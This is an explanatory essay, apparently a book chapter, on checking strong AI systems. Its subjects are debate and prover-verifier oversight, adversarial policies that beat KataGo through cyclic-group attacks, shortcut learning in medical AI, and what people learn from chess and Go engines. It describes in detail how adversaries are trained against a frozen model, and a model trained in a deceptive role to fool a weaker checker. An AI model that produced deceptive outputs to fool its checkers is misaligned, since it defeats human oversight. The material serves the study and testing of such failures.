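In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of questions, including mathematics, programming and science. Debate generally led to better judgements than a single adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, which is when a checker most needs help, debate did not consistently improve on the judge's own answer.

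A dishonest debater may also present a long argument with a mistake that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can beat such arguments without doing much more work than the dishonest one. They proved this for idealised debaters, so the result does not show that doctors would judge better.

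Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a large model to write correct solutions that would convince a much smaller model in an honest role, and wrong solutions that would fool it in a deceptive role. They also trained the smaller model to tell the two kinds of solution apart. As they repeated this process over several rounds, the smaller model became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the solutions written in the honest role.

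When the researchers rewarded the large model only for correct answers, it became more accurate than the model trained to be checkable, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as they had before that training. Developers who want checkable answers may have to accept some loss of accuracy. Training a model to be checkable also requires problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but scarce in difficult diagnosis.

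### A Go move, a scan and a treatment

Suppose a Go engine recommends a move that every professional dislikes. If the move starts a fight in a small enclosed corner, a program may be able to search every line and prove the result, much as shogi programs solve checkmate problems. No program can do this on an open board, but a player can have engines play thousands of games after the recommended move and thousands more after the move the professionals prefer. A difference of ten percentage points in win rate would be clear after about 400 games from each position, while a difference of two points would take nearly 10,000.

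The player can also compare the engine's estimates in similar positions with the results of those games, and repeat the test with a separately trained engine. Two engines trained by self-play may still misjudge the same kinds of position, and a move that works for an engine can be too difficult for a person to follow up correctly over the next 20 moves. Even so, few unexplained answers are easier to check, because mistakes do no harm and another game can start immediately.

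In the second case, a program flags a patient for pancreatic cancer, but the CT scan looks normal to a radiologist. No formal proof is possible, and without a visible mass there is no obvious place to take a biopsy. The natural first check is calibration. If the program is as accurate as REDMOD and 1% of such patients have a hidden cancer, this patient's chance of cancer is about 3.7% (one in 27, as worked out earlier), which is much too low for surgery but high enough to justify a closer look.

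The value of a clear follow-up scan depends on how well the scan detects such an early cancer. Suppose it raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. If it finds 80% of the hidden cancers, a clear result lowers the patient's chance of having cancer from 3.7% to 0.8%. If it finds only 30%, because most of these tumours are still too small to see, the chance falls only to 2.8%, and the patient needs another scan later. A few months without symptoms would prove very little, because REDMOD typically gave its warning more than a year before diagnosis. A second program trained on other hospitals' scans could help in the meantime, but a newer version of REDMOD would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

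The treatment is the hardest to check. Suppose a program recommends a drug that it predicts will reduce deaths within ten years from 10% to 9%. A randomised trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would take more than a decade, because every patient would have to be followed for ten years after joining. By then, doctors would probably be using a different program and perhaps a different drug.

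Researchers could get a result sooner by measuring something usually linked to survival, such as blood pressure or tumour size, but that measure can improve even when a treatment increases deaths. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. The randomised Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

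Old records can't replace a trial either. A hospital could give the program records that end in 2016, ask which patients would be alive ten years later, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Accurate forecasts would show that the program can predict survival under the treatments doctors chose, but not who would have lived longer on another drug, because doctors often choose treatments based on how sick a patient is, which also affects survival. A debate between two models might expose the mistake of using such forecasts to argue for the drug, but neither model could supply the missing ten-year results.

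## Finding failures that a high average hides

A record of past answers covers only the cases that happened to come up. Suppose a Go program plays superbly but always loses from one kind of position, which arises in one ordinary game in 1,000. The flaw lowers the program's average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals, and in that many games the position would have only a 6% chance of arising. A tester would need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but an opponent who knew how to bring it about could win almost every game.

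A novice may handle the same position easily. People learn Go partly from general rules, such as how to count a group's liberties, and these apply to rare shapes as well as common ones. But if a network has learned a slightly wrong rule that gives the right answer in 999 games out of 1,000, training will do very little to correct it.

### Training an opponent for one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a flaw in KataGo by training an adversary, a program built only to beat one particular system. They froze KataGo's network so it could not learn from its defeats. The adversary started with random weights, played repeatedly against the frozen copy, and learned only from its own moves.

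The adversary also searches differently from an ordinary Go program, which assumes that its opponent will reply as it would itself. When the adversary's search reaches KataGo's turn, it uses KataGo's own network to predict the move. It can therefore rate a move highly even if any decent player would punish it, as long as KataGo does not. Wang and colleagues let the adversary query the network on any position but not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this level of access to it.

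An adversary that began by playing at random would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so it first trained against an early, weak version that did not look ahead. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with a longer search, up to 131,072 visits a move. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An earlier adversary exploited a cruder weakness. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. KataGo's estimated chance of winning at that point was above 99.5%. After the researchers added a rule against passing too soon, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness.

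### Cyclic groups

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a ring. The adversary first places a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and begins to fill its liberties. KataGo plays elsewhere and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the entire ring. A beginner could usually prevent this by capturing the small group inside.

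Longer searches helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is stronger than any human once it makes more than about 128 visits. Ten million visits per move take over an hour on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

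The adversary is a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Yet under the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would make it by far the strongest player in the world. Elo ratings work only if a player who usually beats B will also beat the players B usually beats. That fails here, because the novice beats the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, but KataGo would beat the novice.

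People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top KataGo program on the KGS server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost unbeatable. He beat both KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each was searching with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method successfully against several more engines.

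### Why a ring confuses the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion beneath the February 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo then used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from the east, it passes four to the west. In a line or a branching tree, the counts stop at the ends and the total is right. In a ring, they can travel back to where they started, so the network counts the same liberties again. KataGo might then count 12 liberties for a ring that has six, and so fail to defend it.

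Wu was more than 70% confident of the general idea and had some evidence for it. When he edited a position to break the ring, KataGo usually judged it correctly, even if the small group inside was still surrounded. He also estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the network had little chance to learn a better method. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that the network's internal numbers for them diverged clearly at the 26th layer. This supports the idea that the network treats rings differently, but it does not show that the mistake is double counting.

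### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained the attack. This cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. But when the researchers resumed the adversary's training against the repaired program, it won 92% of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

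Another defence had nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of its games to the last one, even at 65,536 visits. The training also made it weaker in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

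For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks were to blame by training a Go program built on a transformer. In this type of network, every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. The program won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits.

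| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits | Retrained adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result is evidence against the narrow form of Wu's explanation, because a transformer does not have to pass messages from neighbour to neighbour. The broader idea could still be right, since a transformer that rarely sees large rings could also learn a rule that fails on them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play itself, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

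They also found an attack that does not use rings. Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position on the whole board. The new adversary set up positions where KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but this rule made the recapture illegal. It won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, though longer searches sharply reduced its success. The same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters.

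The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. One adversary trained separately against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to learn to resist them, so a more efficient way of finding attacks might allow a much more thorough defence.

### Repairs since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) interleaved transformer layers with convolutional ones. This made the program stronger in ordinary play and cut an adversary's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. The added-positions defence had looked even better until somebody retrained the adversary against it, so a fair test of the mixed network would also have to retrain the adversary.

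According to KataGo's project page, its main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. The updates do not mention cyclic groups, and the experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone would fix the problem. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly because it has trained on many more examples, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Groups can differ in size, liberties and internal space, and three or four can be fighting at once, so there are far too many combinations to add by hand.

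### Whether KataGo is superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues against calling Go programs superhuman, because a player who repeatedly beats the strongest programs under normal rules is better than they are in the only sense a match measures. One commenter objected that the real winner was the computer that had discovered the method. The author replied that chess professionals also use computers to prepare for particular opponents, and nobody credits their victories to the computer. The argument became stronger when the attacks kept working after repeated repairs to the programs, because a champion with one unlucky gap in their preparation would have closed it by then.

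However, the researchers had an advantage that no human champion has had to face. Their adversary played about a million games against an opponent that could not learn, and it could check at any moment what move that opponent would make next. A frozen copy of a top professional might also have exploitable habits, but nobody can test this. Without such preparation, people are still far behind KataGo. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading player, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone advantage in each game.

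The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which conditions the word "superhuman" should cover. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave settles for "typically superhuman", and Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Wu's description is the most accurate, because KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play to win an ordinary game but was not against Pelrine.

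Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard that could apply outside Go. A system is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never reliably get a much better result by taking over a few decisions without hindsight. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over for a move or two could save the ring. A medical program would also fail if it missed a fracture that any junior doctor would see, even if it beat specialists on average.

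### Shortcuts in medical images

Using a medical program at a different hospital can expose a flaw as effectively as an opponent trying to fool it, though hospitals rarely face such opponents. The usual cause is that the program relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

In the classic example, from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would therefore have achieved an AUC of 0.86. Networks could easily do this, because a network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue to the hospital was the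 small metal marker that staff place beside the patient to show left and right. The pneumonia network scored an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays were a more extreme case. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections, instead of signs of the disease, to tell the groups apart. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that a network trained this way could score almost perfectly on images from the same sources as its training data, but have an AUC of only about 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

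A shortcut may also come from treatment. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who most needed the diagnosis. Testing at a new hospital might not have revealed this weakness, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains.

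In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63, although neither habit could plausibly be seen in a knee. They were probably detecting differences between clinics, machines and groups of patients. An AUC above 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that a network has discovered something medical, and the surprising predictions from retinal photographs call for similar caution.

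Removing a shortcut at one hospital may not help at another. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that making networks rely less on demographic information reduced differences in accuracy between groups of patients. The improvement held for new patients from the same source but often disappeared at other hospitals. As with KataGo, a repair that works on the cases used to design it still needs to be tested on other cases.

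### New hospitals without an obvious shortcut

A program can also fail at a new hospital because patients, equipment or record-keeping differ. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a widely used program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but in a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, the AUC was 0.63. The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

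Sometimes the program still ranks patients well but its threshold no longer fits, as happened with Google's mammography program in London. This failure is much easier to fix than a shortcut, so a hospital should find out which one it has before retraining or abandoning a program.

### Reworded cases

Language models may depend on how a question is written. Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested this in 2025 by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers", so that a model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the least affected model and 38 for the most affected. The change also makes the questions harder for people, who have to rule out every other option, so some of the drop may not be a failure of reasoning.

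Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. These changes should not have mattered, but the models became about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. This is worrying because people who are frightened or who write English poorly send messages like these.

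Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones may well do better, but a high score on the original wording cannot show that.

### How to test a system

A hospital can look for these failures in four ways, starting with the cheapest. None requires understanding how the program works.

A hospital should first test the program on patients from places that supplied no training data, preferably including its own patients. The program can run without doctors seeing its results, as Google's did in London, while they treat patients as usual. Testers should also check how well the hospital, machine and ward alone predict the disease. If these details predict it nearly as well as the program does, the program may have learned little else. But testing at a new site reveals only the failures that happen there. It cannot expose a shortcut that all hospitals share, such as the chest drain,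 and it gives little evidence of how the program will perform with next year's scanner. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a program makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1%.

The hospital should then break the results down by age, sex, ethnic group, machine, type of disease and whether treatment has already begun. Suppose a program finds 180 of 200 cancers, or 90%. It might have found 175 of 190 common cancers but only five of ten of a rare type. This suggests a problem, but with only ten cases the program's true sensitivity for the rare type could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Checking more subgroups also produces more false leads. If a program is equally good for everyone and testers compare 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference.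 They also can't use a breakdown to find a weakness in a group that was not recorded.

Testers can learn what a program depends on by altering its inputs. They can make changes that should not affect the answer, such as covering the marker in the corner of an X-ray or rewording a patient's message. They should also make changes that ought to affect it, such as removing a tumour from a scan or replacing a normal blood result with a dangerous one. A program that gives the same diagnosis after the tumour is removed was relying on something else. This method finds only the weaknesses that testers think of, and nobody at KataGo had thought of the ring. Clumsy editing can also mislead testers, because a program may react to traces of the editing that real scans don't contain.

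The most demanding step is to have a computer search for the worst case, as Wang and colleagues did. In medicine, the computer would search for realistic changes to a scan or a written case that make the program fail, and doctors would judge whether such a patient could exist. Without that restriction, the search will produce images that no hospital would ever see. After every repair, the testers have to train a new attacker and search again, because a program that the old attacker never beats may still lose to a new one nine times in ten.

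A search may find no failures because the search was weak. In the nine rounds of attack and repair, three intermediate versions of KataGo looked unusually resistant. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no safer than the final one, and that the adversaries had got stuck during training. An attacker's training settings also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of 432 attackers, identical except for those settings, against six defended programs. The strongest 5% against one program were mostly different from the strongest 5% against another, so testers who reuse a single attacker that worked well elsewhere can easily mistake a vulnerable program for a safe one.

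## Learning what the machine knows

A doctor or Go professional who learned what a strong program has learned could use that knowledge without the program and would be more likely to notice its mistakes. Chess is a convenient place to test whether people can learn such knowledge, because people have written about the game for centuries and strong engines can check the answers.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

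AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so its way of judging positions might have had nothing in common with what chess books teach. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) using probes, which are small formulas for estimating a concept from the numbers inside a network.

To build one, the researchers needed a program that labels any position with the concept, for example 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 if not. They ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that one of its layers produced for each position. They then looked for weights that would turn those numbers into the right label:

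estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Each z is one of the layer's numbers, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The procedure penalises large weights, which leaves most of them at zero. For example, if a layer has only three numbers, 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and the probe has weights of 4, 0 and −1 and no constant, the total is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the total into a probability, here 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 73%.

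If the probe also gives the right labels for new positions, the layer must contain information about the concept in a fairly simple form. With so many numbers to choose from, a probe might find a pattern by luck, so as a control McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random values. They also trained probes on the raw board position to see how much the network's own calculations added.

The researchers looked in AlphaZero for the components of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and for 116 other concepts. Their probes found many of them. One reproduced Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Others detected whether a player could capture the enemy queen or was about to be checkmated. Many of these concepts began to emerge after about 32,000 of the million training steps,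 and much the same happened when the researchers trained AlphaZero again from scratch. The probes did badly on some concepts, especially ones about pawns. The method may be at fault, since the board has many pawns and a probe with few non-zero weights cannot take them all into account.

In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong, it rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for this because Stockfish's search follows a series of captures to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the threat.

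As with the networks that could predict race from X-rays, a successful probe does not show that AlphaZero uses the information to choose moves. The probe may have found something else that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Still, the overlap with human concepts lets a person who wants to learn from AlphaZero start from concepts they already know.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

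Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead started with AlphaZero's decisions and looked for a direction in the network that could explain each one. A direction is a list of weights, like a probe's, and a position scores highly on it if the weighted total is large.

They wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they compared two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, and kept only positions where the two preferred different moves. In each of these positions, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a single concept explains the preference. The preferred line might, for instance, make White's pieces more active. They then found the direction with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, for which

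score in the preferred line ≥ score in the inferior line

at every step. (In practice this needs a margin, since a list of zeros would also satisfy it.) If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

A small total weight keeps the concept simple. Suppose a layer's three numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in an inferior one. A weight of 1 on the first number separates the two scores by 0.6. Getting the same separation from the third number alone would take a weight of −6, so the method uses the first.

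Schut and colleagues first tried the method on familiar ideas, using puzzles sorted by strategic theme. The directions it found ranked new positions correctly 92% of the time. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers along a theme's direction, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. Unlike results from a probe alone, this is evidence that the network uses such directions when it chooses moves.

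The method produces many directions, and some apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to another program. For each candidate, they collected positions that showed the concept strongly, and chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the full version's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it the same way on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned a good concept much faster from positions that showed it than from random ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

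The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and recorded the network's internal numbers for each. From each set they extracted the basic directions along which the positions varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of these basic directions:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

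A concept passed if this value was positive for every number of basic directions the researchers allowed. Another 27.1% of concepts failed this test. In the layer the researchers mainly used, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human positions. The raw boards were almost equally varied.

This is a fairly weak test of novelty. It shows that AlphaZero's games express a concept better than a sample of human games does, as measured inside AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might know the concept well but seldom get the chance to use it.

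### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues made puzzles from the surviving concepts and gave them to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. For each of three or four concepts, a player tried to find the best move in four positions. The player then studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried four new positions for each concept. The published percentages match 12 puzzles a round for three of the players and 16 for the other:

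| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the natural move was to bring a bishop to a good square near the centre, and the grandmaster chose it. AlphaZero played the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn move slightly weakened the position of Black's king. In one later line, this let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas without the pawn move White would be lost. The grandmaster called the idea clever. Provoking a pawn move in this way is not new, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, but the quiet queen sacrifice it prepares is very unusual. The grandmaster matched AlphaZero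 in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of the four after it.

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. If they had learned nothing and all the puzzles were equally hard, they would have improved this much by chance only about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore not the most likely explanation for the group's improvement, although the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

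The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have controlled for this. The players could also have learned something much more general than the concepts, for example that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues guarded against this with the student program by also training it on random positions, but they did no equivalent test with people. Kramnik also had an advantage, since he had already studied AlphaZero's play as one of McGrath's co-authors.

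The scoring is also questionable, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Another move might have been just as good, and a player could find AlphaZero's move without understanding it. In one puzzle a grandmaster chose the right move but missed a queen manoeuvre that was part of the plan. In the last round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, and got no credit. It would have been fairer to use a strong engine to measure how much each chosen move worsened the player's position.

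The experiment is encouraging evidence that top players can pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples. It can't show how much they understood or whether they played better afterwards.

### What Go professionals learned

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for a decade. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study the program's sequences.

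Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured whether this kind of study improved their play. They analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, they used the open-source engine Leela Zero to calculate

gap = chance of winning after the engine's move − chance of winning after the player's move

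If the engine's move gives a 54% chance and the player's gives 51%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average was about 3.5.

Two events make it possible to compare different ways of learning. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study the moves it played but not the alternatives it had evaluated. Leela Zero came out in October 2017, followed by programs that displayed its candidate moves, the replies it predicted and its estimated chance of winning after each. Players could also enter a move of their own and see which replies would exploit its weaknesses. The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, but narrowed clearly once players had these tools. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first 50 moves of the game, with none visible between moves 51 and 140.

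Other things could have changed after 2017, so Shin and colleagues compared players doing South Korea's compulsory military service with players who were not. Those in service could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time or computing power to study with an engine. After the open-source engines appeared, the gap fell by 0.28 points more among the other players than among those in service, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.46. A similar comparison from before AlphaGo found no clear effect of military service itself on players' moves.

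Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from seeing the program's reasoning, not from seeing its moves alone. The evidence that they learned something is good, but the contrast between the two periods is less certain. In the comparison with soldiers, the estimated improvement in the months after AlphaGo was 0.08 points, but the true effect could have been anything from an improvement of 0.34 to a decline of 0.18. That range includes the improvement estimated for the later period. Besides showing the program's reasoning, the new tools let players analyse any position they liked, including those from their own defeats, whereas DeepMind had released only a limited number of AlphaGo's games.

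The tools show lines of play with a number at the end of each, which is reasoning only in a loose sense. A professional can use them by memorising the engine's openings, without working out what the good lines have in common. Memorising works best in the first 50 moves, before games have diverged too far, and this is where the improvement was.

The gap cannot show whether a player understood good moves or copied them. Shin and colleagues measured it for a professional who had secretly used an engine in an online match in 2020. Over the first 50 moves, her gap averaged 2.35 points in her other matches but 1.02 in that one, because the program had chosen her moves. Researchers could test whether honest players understood what they studied by giving them unfamiliar positions that call for the same ideas, as Schut and colleagues did in chess.

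### More complicated games

In October 2026, Cerioli and colleagues published a study of the style of professional play instead of its quality. They measured how much the parts of a Go board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point on the board, then added stones at random and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They put the strength of each connection in a matrix. The tension is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many parts of the board are connected. Two groups joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three groups all joined to one another by such links have a tension of 2.

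In a high-tension position, a player cannot deal with one fight at a time, because a move in one place may save or kill a group elsewhere. Human players have traditionally coped by settling their weak groups early. If professionals have learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled, tension in their games should have risen.

Tension in professional Go games has risen, but not only because of AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues analysed about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. Since 2016 it has been close to the level in Leela Zero's games.

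Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began around the time of the first Monte Carlo programs, such as Crazy Stone. Professionals probably learned little from these, because even in 2016 the best such programs needed a head start of several stones against them. Some other change in how professionals played probably started the rise. The peak after 2016 fits the influence of AlphaGo and its successors much better, but there is no comparison group like the soldiers in the Korean study.

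General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise in tension among professionals, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of tension by accident, in tangled local fights that leave many weak groups. A rise in tension is therefore not evidence of greater skill.

They still handle complicated positions less well than engines do. In games that either side could still win, professionals since 2016 lost more than three points on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of programs from computer tournaments. The professionals made hardly any such mistakes in the opening but many more later on. This agrees with the Korean finding that their improvement was confined to the first 50 moves. (KataGo judged the moves, which may favour programs that work in a similar way.)

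### Copying and uniformity

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and other researchers found that players made better moves, and more novel ones, after superhuman Go programs arrived. But Cerioli and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Choi and others, which found that players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns. Beheim, also in 2025, found that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled.

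These findings do not contradict each other, because a move can be new to history and still be what everyone plays. Imagine 100 games in which professionals use ten different openings equally often. Two games picked at random then have a 10% chance of sharing an opening. If an engine introduces a new opening that players use in 60 of the next 100 games, and four old ones survive in ten games each, then 60% of the games are novel. But the chance that two games share an opening has risen to

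0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%

If the new opening is better, players lose nothing by agreeing on it, but they may also copy the engine's mistakes. Professionals who developed their own styles used to test one another's ideas, and a weakness in one player's favourite opening gave others a chance to win. When everyone prepares with the same few engines, a position those engines misjudge may go unchallenged for years. For a similar reason, KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after millions of games against itself.

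Like the shogi players who memorised an engine's lines, Go professionals who copy an AI's moves may make mistakes once a game leaves those lines. This could happen even while the average quality of professionals' moves improves, because a memorised opening raises that average in every game where the opponent plays the expected replies.

### Explaining Go moves in words

People could learn from an engine more easily if its moves came with explanations of their purpose. Some software is designed to extract these explanations from the engine's search. DecodeChess, for example, includes a chess concept in its explanations only if the search shows that the concept affects the course of the game, according to McGrath and colleagues. The explanations can be accurate, but they are limited to concepts that people already have.

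Until recently, language models played Go badly. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) describe LoGos, a language model that plays well and comments on its moves. They first trained it on about 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed, with the analysis written out in sentences. They added 100,000 human commentaries, along with worked solutions in mathematics and programming to teach the model to reason at length. LoGos then practised choosing moves, with rewards based on how highly KataGo rated the move and how accurately LoGos had estimated the chance of winning.

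On 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from early 2025, did so 34.3% of the time. A version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%, so Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to a professional. The test is a looser standard than winning games, because any of several candidate moves counted as correct.

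Ma and colleagues then asked several top amateurs to judge a sample of the model's answers:

| Explanation | Move right | Move wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

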